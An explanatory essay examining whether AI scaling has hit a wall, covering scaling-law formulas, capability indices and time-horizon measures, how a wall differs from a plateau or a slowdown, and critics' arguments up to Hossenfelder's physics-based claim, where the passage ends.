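# Has AI Scaling Hit a Wall or a Plateau, and Can a Few Model Releases Tell Us?

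## What does the scaling hypothesis claim, and how is AI progress measured?

Scaling an AI system means making it more capable by building a larger model, training it on more data and using more computing power. Since 2022, and loudly since November 2024, critics such as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued that this method is reaching a limit, often called a wall. Whether they are right depends on what scaling was supposed to deliver and on the units used to measure the result.

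Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers tune these parameters by having the model predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that such systems keep becoming more capable, without a fundamentally new method, as computing power ("compute"), data and model size grow.

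The best-known statement of the idea is Gwern Branwen's essay *The scaling hypothesis* (2020), prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. On Branwen's account, intelligence comes from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience, at a scale nobody had then reached. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Before the 2020s, most researchers instead expected progress to come from new designs, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

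A scaling law is much narrower than the scaling hypothesis: it is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data or its training compute. Scaling laws don't prove the hypothesis, although people often cite them as if they did. Models could stop becoming more useful even while the formula continued to hold. They could also keep improving by some route that the formula doesn't cover, even if it broke down.

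### The formula

The modern scaling laws come from two papers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each. Loss is a model's average error when predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. More precisely, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%, on the right token.

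Loss fell as a power law in each of the three inputs, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. The exponents were small, at 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5%. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly mattered.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula that has been the standard one since:

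L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable, so increasing N or D can't reduce it. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to finished training runs.

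Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can only make the model larger by using less data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, and attributed much of the difference to the earlier group's use of one fixed training schedule for every run. Their result implied that many of the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of data they were trained on.

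The constants needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of a published chart and refitted the formula. Their constants clearly differed because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded its results. In their version E is 1.8172 (the original had 1.69), A is 482.01, a is 0.3478, B is 2085.43 and b is 0.3658. The corrected formula gives the following results.

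| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the size penalty to about 45% of its previous value (10^−0.3478 ≈ 0.45), and multiplying the data by ten cuts the data penalty to 43%. These proportions are the same at every step, which makes the law predictable, but each step removes less than the one before because the remaining penalty is smaller. Each row also requires a hundred times as much compute as the one above it.

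The formula also shows what happens when only one input grows. If the model in the second row were ten times larger but trained on the same amount of data, the loss would fall from 2.131 to 2.042. Even with an infinitely large model, the loss would be 1.970, still well above E, because the data penalty would not change.

The bottom rows may be unreliable. The largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters, so everything below the second row is extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula extrapolates. The formula describes the original data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it was predicting.

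### Why a straight line is already bad news about cost

Charts of scaling laws usually have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. If loss is proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is compute, the logarithm of the loss is a constant minus 0.05 times the logarithm of C, and the chart shows a straight line sloping gently down. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, but these increases are equally spaced on the chart, so progress looks steady.

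This means compute has to grow as the 20th power of the factor by which the loss falls, so halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Forethought gets the same figure from the 2020 chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3, and describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". It also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Backers of scaling made their case despite this inefficiency, because they saw a great deal of room to spend more and expected that the results might be worth far more than they cost.

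So diminishing returns are part of the law. If the latest tenfold increase reduced loss by less than the previous one did, that would, if anything, confirm it. Showing that the law had failed would take a well-made model whose loss was clearly higher than the formula predicts for its size and data.

When the formula includes a floor E, only the part of the loss above E follows a straight line on these charts. The total loss flattens as it approaches E. Forethought cites a bend of this kind in the 2022 results as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law. That is correct for total loss, but a floor produces such a bend without any change in how training works.

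### Loss and usefulness

A model's loss does not directly measure how useful it is to buyers. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrated this when they tested their own theory. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives losses of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of just over 1%. On a separate collection of web text, the measured difference in prediction error was between 3% and 4%.

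On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The gain was uneven. The score rose from 56% to 70% in anatomy, did not change in machine learning, and fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics, though some single-subject differences are probably noise. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether a model can answer an anatomy question. A small fall in loss can therefore come with a large gain in a particular skill or no gain at all.

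That complicates arguments both for and against a wall. A model might have a higher loss than predicted and still be much better at something people pay for, or it might match the predicted loss and still disappoint its users.

### Where the compute goes

The formula covers only pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Developers now also use compute in two other places.

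One is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and developers reward it for good answers or completed tasks. This works best where a program can check the answer. Coding and mathematics have gained most from it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

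The other is inference, the work a model does when it answers. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model with N parameters takes roughly 2N operations per token to run, compared with 6N per token in training. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 140 billion operations for each token it writes. A reasoning model, one trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, may write thousands of tokens where an older model wrote a few dozen, and the compute per answer rises in proportion. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose with both training compute and inference compute. Both charts had a logarithmic compute axis, so the same diminishing returns apply to inference.

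These uses of compute compete. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers deliberately go far past that ratio, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one. A new model with fewer parameters than its predecessor is therefore poor evidence that scaling has stopped. For the same reason, weak returns from pretraining alone would not show that overall AI progress had stalled.

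### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If loss is not enough to answer the question, one has to measure what models can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. No single benchmark covers a long period, because early models all score near zero on a hard one, and a few years later new models all score near 100%.

The research group Epoch AI gets round this by stitching many tests together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted it from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability c. Each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score is then

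score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of ability on the benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on the one with a slope of 0.21.

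A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. This works because many models have taken more than one test. Suppose one model has taken an easy test, another a hard test, and a third both. The third model's results indicate how much the two tests differ in difficulty, so the first two models can be compared even though they share no test. In practice the estimate rests on many such overlaps, and Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The fit does not use release dates or training compute.

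The predicted scores would stay the same if every ability and difficulty increased by the same amount, or if the scale were stretched and the slopes reduced to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale at two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. New results can slightly change even old models' scores because, according to its *FAQ*, Epoch fits all the data jointly.

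The method's weak point is that it reduces a model's abilities to a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede cannot really capture what a model can do. Their own errors show this, since Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures progress in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had skilled professionals attempt them against the clock, for over 2,500 hours in total. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. AI models then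 attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how fast success drops as tasks get longer. The probability of success is exactly 50% when t equals h. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, a plausible value, should succeed on about 64% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. For 80% success, tasks can take no longer than about 24 minutes.

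METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, while Epoch infers difficulty from the models' results. METR's measure therefore has a unit people can picture, but it covers a narrower range of work.

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale partly because the tasks run from about a second to many hours, and an ordinary axis would bunch all the early models near zero. The more important reason is that the formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so doubling a horizon from one minute to two raises a model's odds on any given task by the same factor as doubling it from one hour to two. A straight line on this chart means that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed interval. It means something different on the loss charts, where the logarithmic axis that matters is the one for resources and a straight line shows that each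 gain takes more resources than the last.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that equal proportional increases in task length are equally hard to achieve. They found that tasks get barely any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

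A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work unattended, as METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times assume someone new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. METR's horizon estimates are also rough, with uncertainty ranges that often reach a factor of two in both directions.

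### What one unit is worth

Epoch AI intends its index to be linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held throughout, the same series of models, each gaining 5 points, would show steady progress on Epoch's chart and exponential growth on a chart of METR's horizon in hours.

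Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every existing measure has this problem. To say that AI is accelerating or hitting a wall, one needs a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. Lewis holds that the available measures track only things related to capability and can distort it badly. This objection is serious, but it is a much bigger problem for claims that progress has slowed than for claims that it has stopped. A different scale can turn a steady rise into a slowing one, but if models stopped improving altogether, their scores would go flat on any scale that ranks them correctly.

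## What is the difference between a wall, a plateau and a slowdown?

"Wall", "plateau" and "slowdown" mean different things, and checking for each takes different evidence, but people on both sides of the argument use the words almost interchangeably.

A hard wall is a level of capability that developers cannot exceed by adding more of a given input. Saying that one exists is a causal claim, and it means little unless it specifies the input. If there is a hard wall for pretraining compute, a developer who has reached it will gain no capability from using ten times as much.

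A plateau is a period in which measured capability barely rises, whatever the reason and whether or not progress later resumes. Anyone can check past scores for a plateau after choosing a measure, a period and a threshold, such as a gain of less than one ECI point in a year.

A slowdown is a drop in the rate of progress to a level still clearly above zero. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A drop from 14 to 7 points a year would be a severe slowdown, but progress would still be slightly faster than it was for non-reasoning models.

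### Plateaus without walls, and walls without plateaus

Progress can stall because developers stop adding an input or stop releasing what they have. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described such a lull in August 2026. The race between labs seemed to have paused while the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release and AI leaders were discussing whether to pace themselves. There was no formal agreement to slow down. If the lull had lasted, the public record would have shown a plateau, even if every lab could have built something better.

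In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year, and then by about 17% a year. The later improvement shows that the slow stretch was not a wall, though someone who saw only that stretch might well have suspected one.

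On the discussion forum LessWrong, the user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the earlier stretch was slow because OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. This is plausible, though gw offers it only as a default explanation against which to judge others. Two years would also cover only about half of the slow stretch.

Overall progress can also continue while one input yields little. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3's capability score was 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement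 learning that comes afterwards. It therefore can't measure such a gain. Even if pretraining had hit a hard wall with GPT-4o, o3 would still have been a large step forward.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point. It models capability as the product of several components, each of which follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster and then flattens towards a ceiling. The product keeps growing after some components have leveled off, though at a declining percentage rate. It plateaus only after the last component has passed its inflection point, where that component's growth starts to slow.

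Whether a new component counts as "scaling" is partly a matter of definition. In a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, the user johnswentworth argued that the debate about barriers to scaling is about whether developers will keep getting similar returns from doing the same things as before. He thought new ideas such as inference compute belonged in a separate discussion because they were then unproven. Another user, Raemon, accepted this but objected that people usually go on to infer that AI based on language models will plateau as a whole. That conclusion holds only if every route to further progress fails, and o3 shows that at least one worked.

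### Six claims inside "scaling breaks down"

That exchange took place under posts in *Leon Lang's Shortform* (Lang, 2022), a running thread of notes. In late 2024, after press reports that new models had disappointed their developers, Lang complained that people who said "scaling breaks down" could mean any of six very different things.

**The loss curve bends.** A developer trains a series of models, subtracts the irreducible loss E from each result and plots the remainder on logarithmic axes. If the claim is true, the larger models lie above the straight line fitted to the smaller ones. More compute would then improve predictive accuracy less than the scaling law implies, and developers could no longer use small runs to plan large ones.

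People can easily see such a bend where none exists, because E is an estimate. Suppose the corrected formula, with E = 1.8172, is exactly right. Each hundredfold increase in compute then leaves 44% of the reducible loss. Someone who subtracts the original estimate of 1.69 from the same results will find that successive increases leave 53%, 60% and 71%, as if the law were breaking down. In another reply to Lang, Gwern Branwen adds that a bend often appears only because a developer chose a training setting badly.

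**Loss keeps falling as the scaling law predicts, but benchmark scores go flat.** *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains how this could happen. A model trained on web text learns whatever reduces its error on that text, including gossip and the habits of internet forums. Early on, this also improves its mathematics, because the web contains some. Later, most of the remaining error has little to do with difficult mathematics, so lowering the loss further barely helps with it. If this is the cause, the limit applies to a particular mixture of data, and a developer can make further progress by training on text closer to the skills it wants.

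**Tasks improve, but too slowly to justify the cost.** Scores keep rising, but each extra point costs more, until developers prefer to spend their money on something else. *Scaling realities*, a November 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, described a similar situation in which scaling still worked technically, but ordinary users noticed less and less improvement, which made launching a larger model a gamble. This claim depends on prices, so cheaper chips or richer customers could make it false without any change in the models.

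**Better or synthetic data doesn't help either.** One of the three problems above persists even after developers switch to cleaner text or synthetic (model-generated) text. The clearest evidence would be two training runs that use the same model size and compute but different data, and give equally disappointing results. A shortage of good text would then probably not be the cause, and developers would lose their most obvious remedy.

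**No kind of model gains from scale.** Lang lists pretrained models, reasoning models and agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. For this claim to be true, extra compute would have to yield almost nothing in all of them. Only this claim of the six describes a general wall, and it is hard to reconcile with the rise of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024.

**Nothing achievable soon will justify the next cluster.** Developers had already committed to most of their computing clusters for the following two or three years. The claim is that no result from those clusters would persuade anyone to pay around $100 billion for the next generation. If so, developers would cancel or shrink projects, and compute would then grow more slowly. Progress might stall for lack of money, even though more compute would still have improved the models.

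### Which of the six would refute the scaling hypothesis?

Lang's readers disagreed about what the claims would prove. The user Noosphere89 took the scaling hypothesis to mean that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important jobs. He held that any one of the last three claims would refute this version of the hypothesis. Of the other three, he considered slow, unprofitable improvement the strongest evidence against it, followed by a lack of improvement on tasks and then a bent loss curve. That order is odd, because no improvement at all on tasks should count against his version more heavily than slow improvement would.

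Other readers cared more about which claim was true. The user cubefox noted that the press reports mentioned a shortage of high-quality text, and inferred that a bent loss curve was probably not the problem. This is right by the full formula, which already predicts a higher loss when data runs short, but a simple chart of loss against compute would still bend. The user p.b. thought the evidence pointed to slow gains that better data had not fixed, and added that the outlook for the next clusters would be worse if a bent curve was causing the slow gains.

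People disagree about what would refute the scaling hypothesis largely because it has several versions. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one. The weak version holds that loss falls as a power law of compute. A bend in that curve would refute it, so the claim ranked last by Noosphere89 becomes decisive. The strong version holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that no result could refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. After any disappointing model, a believer can say that the ability will arrive at the next size up.

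The scaling hypothesis, as most people in this debate use it, lies between those versions, since it predicts more capability from scale but no particular abilities. Only the claim that no kind of model gains from scale contradicts it outright. Flat task scores despite falling loss would contradict it only for pretraining. Slow, unprofitable gains and a canceled cluster are both compatible with it, since it does not predict that progress will be affordable. Neither does Noosphere89's version, so he was wrong to count the canceled cluster as a refutation.

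The user Lorec fairly asked that people who announce that "scaling works" be equally precise. This matters because, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* shows, the industry has applied "scaling" over the years to parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning, but well-established scaling laws exist only for pretraining loss on a fixed kind of data.

### Progress per year and progress per unit of compute

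Much of the confusion between walls and slowdowns comes from charts with dates on the horizontal axis. Progress per year is the product of two quantities:

points per year = points per tenfold increase in compute × tenfold increases per year

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 tenfold increases a year. The returns in the table below are invented for illustration.

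| Case | Growth in compute per year | Tenfold increases per year | Points per tenfold increase | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5× | 0.70 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Compute grows more slowly | 2.24× | 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Returns halve, spending speeds up | 25× | 1.40 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Compute stops growing | 1× | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard wall for compute | 5× | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

When compute grows more slowly, yearly progress halves even though each tenfold increase in compute achieves as much as before. When returns halve and spending speeds up, yearly progress looks healthy even though each tenfold increase achieves half as much. The last two cases produce the same flat line on a chart with dates, and only a chart with compute on the axis could distinguish them. Even that chart wouldn't help if compute had stopped growing, because there would be no increase to measure returns on. In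 *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's loss figures as evidence for that claim, but asked for the same plot with training compute instead of dates.

The table measures returns per tenfold increase. A critic who measures returns per single operation will find that they fall sharply, even in the starting case. Forethought also draws this contrast, judging AI progress impressive when measured against time but unimpressive against resources.

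Better algorithms complicate the calculation because they let developers get more from the same compute. Forethought cites estimates that compute grew fourfold a year and that algorithmic improvements tripled what developers could get from it, for a combined twelvefold gain. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at a little over 40% of its earlier pace.

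Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, doubt that algorithmic progress would continue by itself, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving one halves the other. They use OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They find that this slowdown, without any wall, delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability until 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continues.

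Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute, not research labor, limits the discovery of algorithms. That assumption could fail if AI systems did useful research. They also checked whether returns are constant, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ mainly in the size of the training run. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, but it leveled off slightly at the top. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data. Adjusting for this made the line straighter. They do not call the result decisive, because it rests on only two families.

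### Four curves through four releases

A wall, a plateau and a slowdown each correspond to a curve of y, a model's score, against t, the time in years since the first release.

- Steady progress is a straight line: y = a + bt.
- A slowdown is a line whose slope drops at a time T: y = a + bt until T, then y = a + bT + c(t − T), where c is smaller than b but above zero.
- A plateau is the same line with c = 0, so the score stays at a + bT.
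- An approach to a ceiling is a sigmoid: y = F + H / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))). F is the floor, F + H is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and m is the inflection point.

Four invented models, released six months apart, score 140, 146, 149 and 150. The gains shrink from 6 points to 3 to 1, which many commentators would call a wall. The table shows how closely each curve can match these scores and the score it predicts for a model released a year after the last one.

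| Years since first release | Score | Straight line | Lower slope after a break | Line that goes flat | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 141.3 | 140.0 | 140.0 | 140.5 |
| 0.5 | 146 | 144.6 | 146.0 | 146.0 | 145.4 |
| 1.0 | 149 | 147.9 | 148.0 | 149.5 | 148.5 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 151.2 | 150.0 | 149.5 | 150.0 |
| 2.5 (prediction) | | 157.8 | 154.0 | 149.5 | 150.9 |

The straight line rises by 6.6 points a year. The line with a break rises by 12 points a year for six months and by 4 points a year after that. The line that goes flat also rises by 12 points a year at first, but stops rising after about nine and a half months. The sigmoid has its inflection point at the first release and a ceiling of 151.

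No curve misses any score by more than 1.4 points. Real scores are uncertain by about that much. For example, Epoch AI estimates o3's score at 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5. The straight line fits worst, and its errors follow a suspicious pattern, too high at both ends and too low in the middle. But it has only two adjustable numbers, while the sigmoid and the line with a break have four each, which nearly guarantees a close fit to four scores. Moving the break to 0.7 years and cutting the later slope to 2 points a year would make the line with a break pass through every score exactly.

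The predictions for a year later differ by more than 8 points, so waiting would help to distinguish steady progress from a stall, although one more release may not be enough. Waiting would help much less to distinguish the sigmoid from the line that goes flat, because their predictions end up only 1.4 points apart. We also couldn't tell from a flat score whether the developers had reached a ceiling or had just stopped adding compute.

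Real data are similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later releases. The curves included a straight line, a line with a possible break and five that accelerate. Three of the four measures showed faster progress, but several accelerating curves predicted each of those three well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the comparison could not have favored a sigmoid whatever the data looked like.

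## What did Hossenfelder and others argue?

People who say AI has hit a wall have made two different arguments. Marcus argues that the evidence for scaling is weak because it consists of trends that have held so far but may not continue. Hossenfelder argues from physics that text and images don't contain enough information about the world for a model to learn everything from them. In November 2024, press reports about disappointing new models seemed to support both arguments.

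### Marcus: a trend is not a law

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT's release. In an essay for Fortune (2025), he picks out two of the article's paragraphs as central. In them he complains that scale had improved word prediction, which is not the same as comprehension. He also points out that scaling laws, unlike gravity, are only observations and might not hold forever, and he compares them to Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips holding more and more transistors. He suspected that larger models had already stopped improving much at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted developers to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

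Prominent researchers and executives made fun of Marcus. He recalls in Fortune that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, replied that AI was not hitting a wall, and that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Altman still spoke of scaling in exalted terms in November 2024. In *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, Marcus quotes him comparing the discovery of the scaling results to finding "a new square in the periodic table".

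Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came much closer to Marcus's view. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that same month, he called "scaling laws" a misnomer because they are empirical regularities, not laws of the universe. He admitted that only inductive inference supports the belief that the next two years of progress will resemble the last ten. He was still betting that they would, because he had many times seen people announce obstacles and developers get past them.

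So Marcus and Amodei agree about what kind of thing a scaling law is, but disagree about how far to trust one. That should depend on how far ahead one is looking. Some of the trends in the 2020 scaling paper covered more than seven orders of magnitude, so one more tenfold increase is a modest extrapolation, while five more is a bold one. Marcus's comparison with Moore's law also supports both sides. A skeptic in 1975 could have correctly called Moore's law a mere observation, yet it held for decades afterward. The possibility that a trend could end isn't evidence that it is ending now, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a large improvement on its predecessors, a year after Marcus's essay.

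### The reports of November 2024

Early that month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that the industry was adding processors at the same rate as before without getting the same improvement in intelligence. Three news organizations then published reports from inside the labs within five days.

The Information published the first report on November 9. It was about Orion, the large model OpenAI was preparing to follow GPT-4. Employees who had used Orion said it was better than GPT-4, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some researchers thought it was no more reliable than GPT-4 at certain tasks, including coding. The Information attributed the smaller improvement partly to a shortage of high-quality text.

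Two days later Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that May to start Safe Superintelligence. He said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that everyone was looking for the next thing. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* describes him as perhaps the most influential proponent of the scaling hypothesis, so his remark carried more weight than a longtime critic's would have. But he had been away from OpenAI for six months, and his new company was looking for a different route to advanced AI.

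On November 13 Bloomberg extended the coverage to three companies. It reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets and had particularly struggled with coding questions unlike those it had trained on. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic was behind schedule with Claude 3.5 Opus, whose improvement seemed too small for its size and cost.

People soon read the reports as news of a wall or of the end of scaling. CNN's *AI is hitting a wall* (2024) brought the idea of a wall to a general audience, and the muckrAIkers podcast grouped the three reports in an episode called *The End of Scaling?* Yet The Information's own headline said only that the rate of improvement had slowed. Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, took the Orion story as proof that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, as he had argued that April. But diminishing returns are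 part of the scaling laws, and none of the three reports included a loss for Orion to check against the formula.

One detail in The Information's story even suggests that the scaling law was holding. Altman had told his staff that Orion matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training, so the rest of the run would increase the compute only fivefold. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, a fivefold increase cuts loss by about 8%, while the roughly seventyfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would cut it by about 19%. This estimate is crude because a partly trained model is not equivalent to a finished smaller one, but it implies that Orion should have improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.

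The reports also relied on anonymous insiders, who may see only part of a project. Analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote that December that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic had chosen to use it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. In January 2025, Amodei denied that any larger model had helped to train Sonnet. Anthropic never released 3.5 Opus, so outsiders can't check either account. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it trailed the company's own reasoning models on mathematics and coding.

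Altman publicly answered the reports with one line on X, "there is no wall". He offered no evidence, though OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 about five weeks later. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was a little more specific, telling a company conference on November 19 that a new scaling law was emerging for inference compute. Marcus called this a shell game. He argued that scaling laws were supposed to predict performance from data, parameters and training compute, and that the industry was now applying the name to something else.

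He was right that the new "law" lacked the years of measurement behind the old one. But weak returns from pretraining alone don't mean that AI as a whole has stopped improving. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* came close to this view that month, judging the reports of diminishing returns technically accurate but easy to misread, because work on more powerful systems was continuing.

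### Hossenfelder's argument from physics

Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist with more than 80 published papers, posted her video "AI Scaling Hits Wall, Rumours Say" in the middle of that month. In it she passed on the rumors and gave a reason to expect a wall, based on an idea that physicists call the decoupling of scales. As The Sociable's *The coming AI winter* retells it, with the gaps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

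1. Physics describes the world at separate scales, such as those of animals, molecules, atoms and subatomic particles. The description at each scale works largely without the others.
2. Nobody can infer the finer level from the coarser one. Aristotle could not have discovered the Standard Model, the modern theory of elementary particles, by studying his hand. He would have needed something like the Large Hadron Collider.
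3. Text, pictures and videos record the world at a coarse level.
4. A model trained on them therefore can't learn what lies beneath that level. Beyond some point, more data of the same kind and more compute will not help.

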